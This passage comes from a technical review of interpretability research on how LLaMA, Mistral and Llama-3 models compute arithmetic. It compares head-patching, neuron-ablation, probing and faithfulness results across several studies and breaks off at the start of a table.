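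A high patching score for an operand head therefore does not show that its output depends on which numbers the prompt contains. The list of operand heads may also be incomplete, because the search misses heads that copy the numbers regardless of the operator. Operator heads are easier to interpret because the token they read is the one that changed.

The knockouts partly close this gap. Averaging over many counterfactual sentences mixes many different numbers, so it removes information about both the prompt's digits and its operation. The 69% loss shows that the model needs prompt-specific information from the ten heads together. But the ten include both operand heads and an operator head, so the loss does not show how much of that information is about the numbers. Counterfactuals that keep the operator and change one number would test this directly.

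### Evidence at the MLPs

Zhang and colleagues patched the MLPs in the same way as the heads. Patching those in layers 0 to 16 had almost no effect on the answer's logit, while patching those after layer 17 changed it by roughly 10%.

They then measured what enters and leaves the MLPs. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the MLP's input vector and the unembedding vector of each operand, averaged over 1,000 sentences. The similarity to both operands stays close to zero up to layer 12, rises sharply between layers 12 and 17, and then gradually declines.

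For the answer, they used only what each MLP adds to the stream, which is its output minus its input. From layer 17 on, this contribution becomes more similar to the correct answer and less similar to other candidate numbers. The two similarity curves have the same general shapes in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B.

The timing fits the proposed mechanism well, since the operands become readable in the layers that contain most of the key heads and the answer emerges immediately afterwards. The similarity measurement also provides some of the evidence that patching lacked, because it tracks the particular numbers in the prompt. However, the operand curve has a weaker control than the answer curve because it includes no digits other than the two operands. If the digits' unembedding vectors resemble each other, a general expectation of a digit would raise the similarity to all of them. The decline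 after layer 17 counts against this explanation, because such an expectation should persist until the output. Measuring the similarity again with L12H22 and L13H11 knocked out would test whether these heads cause the rise.

For the prompt "4 + 3 =", Zhang and colleagues compared each MLP's contribution with every number token. In layers 17 and 19, the closest numbers are the operands, 3 and 4. In layers 20 and 21, they are 6 and 1. The answer, 7, ranks highest in layers 22, 23, 25 and 27. Its neighbours 6 and 8 also rank high in layer 23 but lower in later layers.

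The researchers infer that the model first finds the rough size of the answer and then the exact digit. They compare this with a binary adder, whose partial results for 3 + 4 are 1, 3 and 7. The progression from the operands to nearby values to the answer agrees with the averages over 1,000 sentences. The meaning of the 6 and the 1 is much less certain. They add up to 7, but so do 4 of the 45 possible pairs of different digits, and one example cannot rule out coincidence.

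### Heads that specialize by operation

Yu and Ananiadou objected that an earlier paper by the same group had identified a few important heads for addition without explaining how they influence the MLPs. They zeroed each head in turn in Llama-7B, as they did in GPT-J, and measured accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems. The problems cover the four operations, each in four prompt forms, and include numbers written as digits and as words.

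The intact model answered 74.8% of the problems correctly. Removing a single head lowered accuracy by no more than 2% for 976 heads, and by 10 points or more for only three: L17H22, L15H9 and L14H19. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after removing each of the five most important heads.

| Operation | Intact model | Without L17H22 | Without L15H9 | Without L14H19 | Without L15H23 | Without L16H1 |
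|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 89.7 | 91.6 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 79.1 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 13.8 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| All | 74.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 68.1 | 68.7 |

Removing L17H22 lowers accuracy by 53.9 points in addition and 3.2 in division, while removing L14H19 lowers it by 4.3 points in addition and 37.6 in division. Accuracy is a coarse measure because a small disturbance can change more answers in an operation where the model is already unsure. This could explain why removing L14H19 hurts division more, but not why removing L17H22 hurts addition more.

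No single head matters much for multiplication. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that multiplication uses more key heads than addition, since each head then contributes a smaller share. The division results fit less well, because division also had more key heads than addition in LLaMA2-7B, yet one head accounts for most of the loss in Llama-7B.

Yu and Ananiadou propose that these heads store parameters for memorized one-digit arithmetic. Removing L17H22 reduced accuracy on one-digit, two-digit and three-digit addition by similar proportions (46.5%, 58.4% and 52.5%), which is consistent with longer sums relying on one-digit ones. They also compared steps that need only a memorized sum with steps that also need a carry. For example, the first digit of the answer is 1 + 3 in "15 + 32 =" but 1 + 3 + 1 in "15 + 37 =". Removing the most important head lowered accuracy by 59.2% on additions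 without a carry and 57.1% on additions with one. The gap was wider in subtraction (49.8% and 65.5%) and division (63.6% and 75.2%).

These results also fit a head that only moves digits. If the 3 never reaches the last token, the model fails at both 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 1, whatever the length of the number. The similar losses are evidence against the heads handling only the carry, but they don't distinguish memorizing from moving digits.

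### The four-stage chain

To find out how the heads affect the answer, Yu and Ananiadou developed comparative neuron analysis, which compares the same MLP neuron in the intact model and in the model without a particular head. A neuron here is a unit inside the MLP. It has an activation m, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector v, so it adds m·v to the stream. Its importance is the amount by which this addition raises the log probability of the predicted token w:

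importance = log p(w | x + a + m·v) − log p(w | x + a)

where x is the stream entering the layer and a is the output of the layer's attention.

In "3 + 5 =", the neurons that lose the most importance without L17H22 have output vectors that raise the answer's score. Neuron 3696 in layer 28 raises the scores of "8", "eight" and the French and German words for eight, and its activation falls from 6.21 to 0.95 without the head. Two other neurons, in layers 19 and 25, also have "eight" among their top tokens and lose most of their activation.

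Yu and Ananiadou then tested all one-digit additions and subtractions. For each problem, they disabled the 99 neurons that the loss of L17H22 affected most, and accuracy fell by 100%. When they kept those 99 and disabled every other neuron in layers 17 to 31, accuracy fell by only 3.9%. From these tests and others on the early layers, they assembled a chain with four stages:

1. In feature enhancing, MLP neurons in the early layers add information about each number at that number's own position. Most of these neurons' output vectors look meaningless through the unembedding matrix. After passing through the value and output matrices of a middle attention layer, they favour tokens such as "three", "III" and "triple".
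2. In feature transferring, attention layers convert this information into the readable form and move it to the last token.
3. In feature predicting, an arithmetic head such as L17H22 activates the late MLP neurons that favour the answer.
4. In prediction enhancing, the lower of these neurons activate the higher ones, and together they raise the answer's probability.

The evidence for the first stage is strong. Yu and Ananiadou disabled 1,953 of the 176,128 neurons in layers 0 to 15, choosing those whose transformed vectors favour numbers or operations. Accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction fell by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons. The evidence for the fourth stage is weaker. Disabling the lowest of the 99 important neurons reduced the activation of the important neurons by 15.8% in addition and subtraction, but by only 1.3% in division.

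The chain is also less complete for division in general. Disabling the 99 neurons that depend most on L14H19 cut accuracy by 84.6%, but keeping them and disabling the other late neurons still cut it by 48.7%, so those other neurons also contribute a good deal to division. Yu and Ananiadou caution that the theory behind reading vectors through the unembedding matrix is incomplete and that other ways of disabling a head may give different results.

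### Moving the operands or helping to calculate

In Zhang and colleagues' account, the heads only find the operands and the operator and pass them to the MLPs. Yu and Ananiadou place this transfer in an earlier stage and treat L17H22 as part of the prediction. In both accounts, the answer emerges from late MLPs. Disabling 99 neurons eliminates all accuracy, which implies that L17H22 works mainly through those neurons. The accounts differ on whether the head passes these neurons the operands or something closer to the answer.

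The fall in activation doesn't settle this, because a neuron that responds to sums equal to 8 has to receive both the 3 and the 5, and would stop activating if the head that delivers either one were missing.

Specialization looks like better evidence for Yu and Ananiadou's account, because every operation needs the operands and a head that only copies them should serve every operation. But copying heads could also specialize if the choice of head depends on the operator. Once operator information has reached the last token, it can change the queries there, so the model could fetch the same digits through L17H22 for a sum and through L14H19 for a quotient. Zhang and colleagues' patching supports this possibility, since their operand heads changed their output when only the operator was removed.

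For addition, moving the operands may not be fully separate from calculating the result. With fixed attention weights, a head that reads both operands writes the sum of one vector for each. If the model represents a number's size by how far a vector extends in some direction, adding the vectors for 3 and 5 gives the vector for a number of size 8. Copying both operands to the same place would then already perform a rough addition, but it would not multiply them.

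Other studies also attribute part of the calculation to attention. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer while attention layers mainly perform modular addition, such as working out whether the answer is even or odd. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, find that a few middle-layer heads control the carry. A carry is a partial result, so a head that moves one to the last token would be transporting the output of an earlier calculation, not an operand.

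A patching experiment with different operators could distinguish between the accounts. It would insert the output of L17H22 from "6 + 2 =" into "9 − 4 =", where the unpatched answer is 5. If the head promotes the answer to its own prompt, the probability of 8 should rise. If it delivers both operands, the later MLPs should subtract them and favour 4. If it delivers only the first operand, the model should shift towards 6 − 4 = 2, and if it delivers only the second, towards 9 − 2 = 7.

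The test works only if other heads supply the minus sign. If L17H22 also carried the operator, the transport account would predict 8 as well, so an experimenter would first have to swap the head's output between "6 + 2 =" and "6 − 2 =" and check that the answer stays the same. Heads that still deliver the 9 and the 4 would weaken the effect in every case. In the closest existing experiment, Stolfo and colleagues kept the answer the same and the attention effect persisted. This favours transport, but they patched whole layers and could have missed a single head that promotes the answer.

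## Late 2024: A minimal set of heads for each operation in Llama-3-8B

Zhang and colleagues and Yu and Ananiadou ranked attention heads by how much worse the LLaMA models performed without them. Neither study tested whether a few heads are enough when all the others stop supplying information about the particular prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran that test on Llama-3-8B in a paper released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025. Six heads were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, and 20 were enough for multiplication. Three heads are in all four sets. One attends to the operator, one to the second operand and one to the first operand.

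### Searching for the heads

The prompts are four-token formulas, such as "226 - 68 =". The operands lie between 0 and 300, and the answer has to be a single token, which excludes negative differences and products above 1,000. Division results are rounded down, so the answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" is 11. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues put no solved examples before the problem, so that the circuit would contain only components directly linked to arithmetic. Without examples, Llama-3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly.

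The researchers used 100 prompts per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. A head that looked important only because of the particular numbers in the first 100 prompts would not help the circuit on the second 100.

For each prompt, they drew a random counterfactual prompt with a different answer and swapped in the output of one component at one position. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, so four positions give 4,224 swaps per pair of prompts. Both numbers and the operator differ in a pair such as "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", so the search can detect heads that carry any of the three, including the number-copying heads that Zhang and colleagues' counterfactuals could miss.

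The MLPs had larger effects than the heads. The first MLP mattered at the positions of the operands and the operator, and the MLPs in the middle and late layers mattered at the last token, as in GPT-J. Only a few of the 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect. To find out how many the model needs, the researchers built circuits with every MLP and a varying number of heads, and measured each circuit's faithfulness separately for each operation.

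### What the faithfulness score measures

The score compares three versions of the model. M is the intact model, c is the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component mean-ablated. For each version, NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Faithfulness is then

F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)]

NL(M) is always 1, because the intact model gives the correct answer the highest logit on every prompt in the test. The score is therefore 1 if the circuit also ranks the correct answer first, and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model.

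Nikankin and colleagues use this ratio as a proxy for accuracy, but the two can differ widely. In an invented example, the fully ablated model gives the correct answer, 158, a logit of 10 and its top token a logit of 20, so NL(∅) is 0.5. The circuit gives 158 a logit of 19 and 157 a logit of 20, so NL(c) is 0.95. Faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, yet the circuit answers 157. A circuit that did this on every prompt would have a faithfulness of 0.9 and an accuracy of zero. A score of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean the circuit answers 97% of the prompts correctly.

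The ratio is less sensitive to a constant shift in the logits than the percentage change in a raw logit, which Zhang and colleagues used. Adding 40 to every logit in the example changes NL(∅) to 50/60 and NL(c) to 59/60, but faithfulness stays at 0.9. The shift cancels exactly when the ablated model and the circuit have the same top logit, and approximately when their top logits are close.

Mamidanna and colleagues instead define faithfulness as the share of prompts answered correctly by the full model that the reduced model also answers correctly, so 157 gets no credit. Naganna and colleagues use the normalized logit, but they keep every attention head intact and ablate only MLP neurons from layer 16 on, so their scores don't show how many heads the model needs.

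### Six heads for three operations, 20 for multiplication

The table gives the circuits Nikankin and colleagues chose as the best compromise between few heads and high faithfulness. L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 are in all four circuits, and the last column lists each circuit's other heads.

| Operation | Heads | Share of the 1,024 heads | Faithfulness | Heads besides L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
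| Addition | 6 | 0.6% | 0.97 | L5H3, L5H31, L14H12 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.6% | 0.98 | L13H21, L13H22, L14H12 |
| Division | 6 | 0.6% | 0.96 | L5H31, L15H14, L18H16 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 2.0% | 0.90 | L5H30, L8H15, L9H26, L13H18, L13H21, L13H22, L14H12, L14H13, L15H8, L15H14, L15H15, L16H3, L17H24, L17H26, L18H16, L20H2, L22H1 |

The four circuits use 22 different heads, or 2.1% of the model's total. Twelve of these appear only in multiplication and one, L5H3, only in addition. Six heads serve two or three operations, and the other three serve all four. Addition, subtraction and division use six heads each. Besides the three heads common to all operations, addition shares L14H12 with subtraction and L5H31 with division. All six subtraction heads are also in the multiplication circuit.

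These counts depend on where the researchers stopped. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 0.90, while the other operations reach at least 0.96 with six, so requiring 0.96 for every operation would widen the gap. The sets are also minimal only among the circuits the researchers tried. There are about 1.6 quadrillion ways to choose six heads from 1,024, and nobody has checked whether another choice does better.

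The remaining 1,018 heads may still contribute in a six-head circuit, because their averaged outputs can pass later layers the information that the prompt is a calculation and that a number should come next. All 32 MLPs also run normally at every position. The result therefore shows only that six heads can supply nearly everything specific to the prompt while the rest of the network is in place. The researchers found similarly sparse sets of heads in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

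### How "226 - 68 =" passes through the three shared heads

To see what the shared heads do, Nikankin and colleagues averaged their attention weights over the prompts. At the last token, each head attends to a single earlier position. In layer order, the information in "226 - 68 =" moves as follows:

1. In layer 0, the MLP adds information about each token at that token's own position.
2. In layer 2, L2H2 attends from "=" to "-" and copies the vector there into the residual stream at the last token.
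3. In layer 15, L15H13 attends to "68" and adds the second operand.
4. In layer 16, L16H21 attends to "226" and adds the first operand.
5. In layers 16 to 31, the MLPs at the last token turn the combined vector into a prediction of 158.

In Llama-3-8B, each layer's MLP comes after its attention, so the MLP in layer 16 is the first to receive the operator and both operands from these heads.

This arrangement is simpler than the one in LLaMA2-7B, where L12H22 attends to both numbers at once, which makes their order harder to recover. In Llama-3-8B, different heads carry the two numbers to the last token. These heads have different output matrices, so the MLPs can tell the first operand from the second by the directions in which the heads write.

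The operator reaches the last token 13 layers before the second operand, so it could influence which heads contribute in later layers by changing their queries there. This would explain how L13H21 and L13H22 can matter for subtraction and multiplication but not for addition. The study doesn't test this. It prints attention patterns only for the three shared heads, and the contribution of the other 19 is much less clear.

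### Testing whether each head copies only its own token

Attention weights alone can't show whether L15H13 fetches the operand 68 or a result that earlier layers have already calculated at that position.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting to zero all the attention that moves information into the position each head reads. For L15H13, they blocked everything earlier heads would have brought to "68", so the vector there could depend only on the token "68" and how the MLPs processed it. The blocking did not affect the circuit's performance, and the result was the same for L2H2 and L16H21. They conclude that each head copies information only about the token it attends to.

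The test is most informative for L15H13, because the 15 earlier layers could have moved information about both the first operand and the operator to "68". For L2H2, only layers 0 and 1 could have moved information about the first operand to the operator's position. For L16H21, the outcome was nearly certain in advance, because "226" is the first token of the formula.

The result also narrows down how the heads distinguish the two operands. Llama-3-8B uses positional information only inside its attention layers, so with incoming attention blocked, the vector at "68" is the same whether 68 is the first or second operand. L15H13 still selects the second operand, so it must rely on position, for instance by attending to a number just before the last token.

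Unchanged performance shows that the model can do without further information at "68", but such information may still be present when attention runs normally. The researchers also report this result for the circuit, where averages already replace most of the heads that could have brought information to "68". A test on the intact model that reported the change in accuracy would be stronger evidence.

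### The first MLP as an enriched number embedding

If the heads copy only single tokens, how useful their output is depends on how the model represents each number at its own position. In Llama-3-8B, as in GPT-J, later layers rely on what the first MLP adds to the number's embedding.

Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons of the first MLP one at a time at the operand and operator positions. Few had a large effect, and keeping about 1% of them was enough for high faithfulness, even when the circuit also kept only the top 1% of neurons in the middle and late layers. They then recorded how strongly each important neuron responded to the numbers from 0 to 300. Neuron 7101 activates for numbers above 100, neuron 8969 for numbers that end in 8, and neuron 6206 for numbers near 17 or 170.

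In "226 - 68 =", neuron 7101 should thus respond to 226 but not to 68, and neuron 8969 to 68 but not to 226. The researchers call the first MLP an "effective embedding", a term from earlier work on attention heads, because its output at a position works like a richer version of the token's vector. They could study it one token at a time because they found no heads before it that move information between the operand and operator positions. The operand heads then deliver a number along with properties such as its approximate size and last digit, and the late MLPs can use these properties without working them out from an arbitrary token vector.

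### Where the answer appears

Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and position to predict the answer. The probes were highly accurate only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on. They failed at the second operand, "68", which, like the copy-only test, is evidence that the model does not calculate the answer there.

The layer where the answer first becomes readable depends on the probe. Naganna and colleagues trained probes on the same model with 9,399 prompts of this form and 990 different answers, which leaves fewer than eight training examples per answer. Their probes first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92.4% at layer 29. The original study could draw on more than 200,000 correctly answered prompts, because addition alone has 90,601 ordered pairs of operands. With more training data, a probe may detect a weaker signal in an earlier layer. In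 both studies, the answer becomes readable only after L16H21 has delivered the first operand.

Within the MLPs from layer 16 on, Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons at the last token and ranked them by their effect. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. To see what these neurons respond to, they plotted each one's activation for every pair of operands. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of tokens in that range. Neuron 8806 in layer 30 activates for subtractions with equal operands and raises the logit of "0". Other neurons respond to a single operand, for example when it is below 100 or leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. These often write features for later layers instead of raising the logit of an answer.

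The researchers call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. No single neuron calculates 158. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 and one that favours even results together leave 16 candidates, and a third that favours results ending in 8 leaves only 158, 168 and 178. The model produces the correct answer when enough of these neurons favour it. The researchers defined pattern types such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and an algorithm assigned a type to 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

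Two removal experiments link the patterns to the model's answers. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on prompts that don't. Removing the neurons that match a particular prompt did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns don't match it. The assignment of neurons to types is less certain than these results, because a neuron qualifies if 60% of its strongest prompts fit a pattern, the algorithm tries many patterns on every neuron, and the researchers set the threshold by estimating the errors by hand.

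The top neurons of two operations overlap by 54% on average, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of 3,200, about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each list, appear on both. The operator that L2H2 carries therefore has to change the activity of the late MLPs considerably, even though the same two heads supply the operands.

This division of labour is also relevant to the disagreement over whether arithmetic heads calculate. In Llama-3-8B, each of the three shared heads reads only one token, so none of them can combine two operands. The model must combine the operands at the last token, after these heads have written to it. But the copy-only test doesn't cover the operation-specific heads, so one of them could still contribute a partial result.

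### Why multiplication might need more heads

Nikankin and colleagues show that multiplication needs more than three times as many heads as the other operations, that its circuit is still less faithful, and that the model is least accurate at multiplication. They don't explain why. The explanations below are conjectures, and the paper's tables and other studies support some of them better than others.

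Multiplication may require more exact information about the operands than addition does. If the last token receives 24 instead of 23, the answer to "23 + 40 =" is off by 1, while the answer to "23 × 40 =" is off by 40. Several heads that each copy part of the model's information about a number could together provide the necessary precision. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which splits the attention of the related Llama-3.1-8B into sparse units, reports that each arithmetic unit fetches certain operands according to several unrelated patterns. Its main example is an addition, so it shows that operands can arrive in pieces but not that multiplication needs more pieces than addition does.

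A second possibility is that multiplication takes more steps. No head in the addition or subtraction circuit comes after layer 16. Division has one later head, L18H16, and multiplication has five, in layers 17 to 22. By these layers, MLPs have already begun to produce the answer, so the late heads might read an operand again after part of the calculation is complete. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes multiplication of large numbers as a series of intermediate steps, unlike addition. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, to multiply, an idealized transformer needs written reasoning whose length grows at least in proportion to the number of digits, while addition has no such requirement. Both papers concern numbers written digit by digit, whereas Llama-3-8B receives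 each operand whole and answers in a single step. The attention patterns of the five late heads would test this possibility more directly.

The head count may also reflect how the researchers selected heads. If many heads each contribute a little, their patching scores are small and noisy, and a ranking based on 100 prompts may place useful heads below useless ones. The circuit then has to take in some useless heads to include all the useful ones. Yu and Ananiadou found that no single head mattered much for multiplication in Llama-7B, which is consistent with the work being spread across many heads, but that spread would itself need an explanation.

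Division is also hard to do by hand, but it needs only six heads. The choice of prompts may make division easier. With operands from 0 to 300, half of all whole-number divisions have the answer 0, because the first operand is smaller than the second, and another quarter have the answer 1. If the 100 prompts follow this distribution, a circuit can answer most of them correctly by comparing the sizes of the operands. In LLaMA2-7B, where Zhang and colleagues patched heads on different prompts, division had more key heads than addition. Repeating the search in Llama-3-8B with divisions that have evenly spread answers would show how much of the difference between division and multiplication comes from the prompts. The multiplication prompts are also unusual because only about 5,800 of the 90,601 ordered pairs of operands have a product of at most 1,000, and one operand in these pairs is always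 small.

Results from two later studies suggest that multiplication's difficulty is real, although neither identifies its cause. Mamidanna and colleagues allowed the last token of Llama-3-8B to read the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. Multiplication did worst of the four operations, with the restricted model still getting 71% of the answers that the full model gets right. This is expected from the head list, because 14 of the 20 multiplication heads lie outside those two layers. Naganna and colleagues kept all the attention heads but only those late-layer neurons that matter in formulas, word problems and code alike. Addition and subtraction came close to the full model with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division improved more gradually as neurons were added. Multiplication therefore needs more from the late MLPs even when every head is available, so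 the need to deliver two numbers and an operator is unlikely to be the only reason it uses so many heads.

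## 2025: The layers in which the last token reads the operands

Nikankin and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for the heads that matter and replaced the others with averages. In September 2025, Mamidanna and colleagues tested in how many layers the same model needs its tokens to exchange information. They blocked the exchange in more and more layers until the model stopped answering correctly. They also added prompts with three operands, such as "42 + 20 + 15 =", where the model could add 42 and 20 at an early token and 15 later. On these prompts, the last token has to read the other tokens in only two of the 32 layers, 15 and 16.

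The operands in this study lie between 0 and 100 and the answers between 0 and 999, so every number is a single token. The two-operand prompts contain no spaces and end in "=". The three-operand prompts end in a space, which Llama-3-8B encodes as a separate token, so their last token is the space after "=".

### Context-aware mean ablation

The first of the study's two tools removes the information that tokens have received about each other's numbers. For "42 + 20 + 15 =" and the first 15 layers, it works as follows:

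1. Choose a position, such as that of "20".
2. Draw many prompts of the same form that have 20 at this position and random numbers elsewhere, such as "7 + 20 + 63 =".
3. Run the first 15 layers on each of them and average the residual streams at the position of "20".
4. Repeat this for every other position.
5. Run the remaining layers on the averages instead of the vectors that the model computed for the original prompt.

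In symbols, the vector at position t after the first L layers becomes

h̃(L, t) = E[ h′(L, t) | x′(t) = x(t) ]

where x is the original prompt, x′ is a random prompt of the same form with the same token at position t, and h′ is the residual stream for x′.

The average at "20" still encodes the number 20 and its place as the second operand of a sum, but nothing about 42. At "42" the average changes nothing, because no number comes before it. The last token is the same in every prompt, so the average there runs over all three operands and encodes none of them. It still encodes everything the A + B + C prompts share, such as the fact that the next token should be the result of an addition.

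### Attention-based peeking

The second tool changes the attention mask. To block a position, Mamidanna and colleagues set a head's score for it to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. A token with full access reads all earlier positions, and a token with self-access reads only its own. In both settings, they also let the token read the marker at the beginning of every Llama prompt. Heads often put much of their weight on this marker, and blocking it ruined the model's performance.

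Researchers can apply the mask in any layer, whereas the averaging has to cover consecutive layers starting from the first. The mask also removes everything that a token would have read, while averaging removes only the part that varies with the numbers.

To score a reduced model s against the full model m, the study defines faithfulness as the share of the full model's correct answers that survive:

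faithfulness(s) = P( s(x) = y | m(x) = y )

where y is the correct answer to prompt x.

### Locating the two layers

Mamidanna and colleagues searched in three steps, using A + B + C prompts. They began by averaging the first L layers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Faithfulness stayed high up to L = 15 and collapsed at L = 16, so layers 0 to 14 can run without tokens exchanging prompt-specific information, but layer 15 can't.

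Next, they let every token except the last attend only to itself from layer 15 on. Faithfulness did not fall, so at this stage the last token only has to be able to read the operand tokens, which don't need to read other tokens.

Finally, they also blocked the last token from reading the other tokens, starting from the final layer and working backwards. Faithfulness stayed high as long as the last token could read the others in layers 15 and 16. The resulting model correctly answers 99.5% of the prompts that the full model gets right. They call it the All-for-One subgraph, because all computation that depends on the particular numbers happens at one token.

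They then applied the same subgraph to seven other tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of the full model | Faithfulness of the subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 |

The score for A − B + C is hard to interpret because the full model gets fewer than a third of these prompts right. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect it has no consistent method for them. Llama-3.1-8B does have a consistent method, and the subgraph scores 0.967 in that model.

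Oddly, the subgraph loses more on sums of two numbers than on sums of three. The heads that Nikankin and colleagues found don't explain this, because four of the six heads in each of their addition and subtraction circuits lie outside layers 15 and 16, yet the subgraph scores 0.987 on subtraction. The form of the prompt may matter more than the operation, since the subgraph scores 1.000 on "The sum of A and B is" but fails on word problems and code.

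A later study confirms where the window ends. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested Llama-3-8B on additions with operands up to 999, in prompts such as "Calculate: 123+456 =". Setting the output of all attention to zero from layer 16 on reduced accuracy to about 0%. Starting one layer later left it at 99.9% or more, on prompts that the intact model answers correctly. (Yan counts layers from 1, so these are layers 17 and 18 in the paper.)

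Another of Yan's experiments is harder to reconcile with this account. Yan copies the residual stream from one addition into another at every position except the last. When the copy is made after layer 15, the model still gives the first addition's sum about 99% of the time. If L15H13 had already brought the second operand to the last token by then, the model should mix numbers from the two prompts. Perhaps the last token can read both operands again in layer 16. The boundary in the table may also be off by one layer, since the paper places it at layer 16 in some passages and 17 in others.

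### What the early layers still contribute

The result does not mean that attention between tokens is unnecessary in the first 15 layers. The averages come from runs on complete prompts, so they include whatever the early layers extract from the form of the prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four replacements that lack this information: copying the original token embeddings past the first 15 layers, averaging over prompts made of random vocabulary tokens, running each token through the early layers on its own, and restricting every token to self-access in those layers. All four had a faithfulness of zero.

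Performance also dropped when the averaging stopped at or before layer 6, even though the last token could then read the others in many more layers. In the subgraph, every token except the last can read only itself once the averaging ends. The calculation therefore needs information that the early layers of Llama-3-8B move between tokens, but this information is the same for all prompts of one type.

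### Why the operator head in layer 2 does not show up

The operator is one candidate for this shared information. The attention head L2H2, which is in all four of Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, copies the operator to the last token well before the window. Yet Mamidanna and colleagues average away the prompt-specific content of layer 2 with almost no loss.

Nikankin and colleagues averaged over prompts with all four operators, whereas Mamidanna and colleagues kept the operators fixed and varied only the operands. L2H2 therefore copies the same plus sign in every prompt that Mamidanna and colleagues averaged for "42 + 20 + 15 =", and averaging preserves its contribution. Their experiment shows where the operands are transferred but does not test when the operator arrives.

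The model fails completely when tokens are limited to self-access in the early layers, which hints that the operator has to reach the last token before layer 15. In that test L2H2 can't read the operator, but the last token can still read it in layers 15 and 16. The model may fail because the query of an operand head such as L15H13 depends on information already at the last token. But the test doesn't isolate the operator, because it also deprives every token of all other context. A cleaner test would repeat the averaging with random operators as well as random operands. If faithfulness then collapsed as soon as the averaging covered layer 2, the early arrival of the operator would matter in the same way as the later arrival of the numbers.

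Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last token's access to all other tokens except the start marker in one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 was also important for A − B + C and A − B − C. The A − B − C result is surprising because the subgraph averages layer 13 away and still has a faithfulness of 0.995 on that task.

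Mamidanna and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy. It could arise because the two tools remove different information. A cut in layer 13 removes everything that the last token reads in that layer, while averaging keeps whatever does not depend on the numbers. The layer might therefore supply information about the subtraction itself. Nikankin and colleagues' circuits are consistent with this, as heads L13H21 and L13H22 are in the subtraction circuit but not the addition circuit.

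### Pruning 64 heads to five or eight

To find out which of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 do the transfer, Mamidanna and colleagues started from the subgraph and removed heads one at a time. At each step they measured the accuracy without each remaining head, then removed the one whose absence lowered accuracy the least.

For A + B + C, accuracy was still 95.5% after the removal of 59 heads, which left only L15H3, L15H13, L15H31, L16H1 and L16H21. For A + B − C, accuracy was 95.0% with eight heads left. Both sets include L15H3, L15H13, L16H1 and L16H21. Removing more heads reduces accuracy steeply. For A + B + C, it falls to 93.0% without L15H31, to 64.5% when L16H1 is also removed, and to 8.5% when L15H13 is removed as well.

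The researchers repeated the pruning in the full model, with attention in all other layers intact. Five heads kept 98.8% on A + B + C and six kept 98.6% on A + B − C. All of these heads had survived the first search, so they are not an artefact of the subgraph. A smaller or better set may exist, because the procedure never restores a discarded head. The counts also exclude heads outside the two layers, so they cannot be compared with the six heads of the two-operand circuits.

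Averaged over 100 three-operand prompts, L16H21 attends from the last token to the first operand, L15H13 to the second and L15H3 to the third. L16H21 and L15H13 attend to the same operands in two-operand prompts, but L15H3 is in none of the two-operand circuits. L15H13 reads the second operand even when the third is nearer to the last token, so it doesn't simply look for the nearest number, which two-operand prompts alone couldn't rule out.

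Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested these roles causally in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). The study is mainly about whether AI agents can work out what the parts of a circuit do. As a reference for grading the agents, the researchers first established the roles of ten components by hand, using 99 A + B + C prompts that Llama-3-8B answers correctly. They set each operand head's output at the last token to zero. They also replaced that output with the one from a prompt that differed in only one operand, and counted how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer.

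| Head | Operand it reads | Accuracy without the head | Switches to the other answer |
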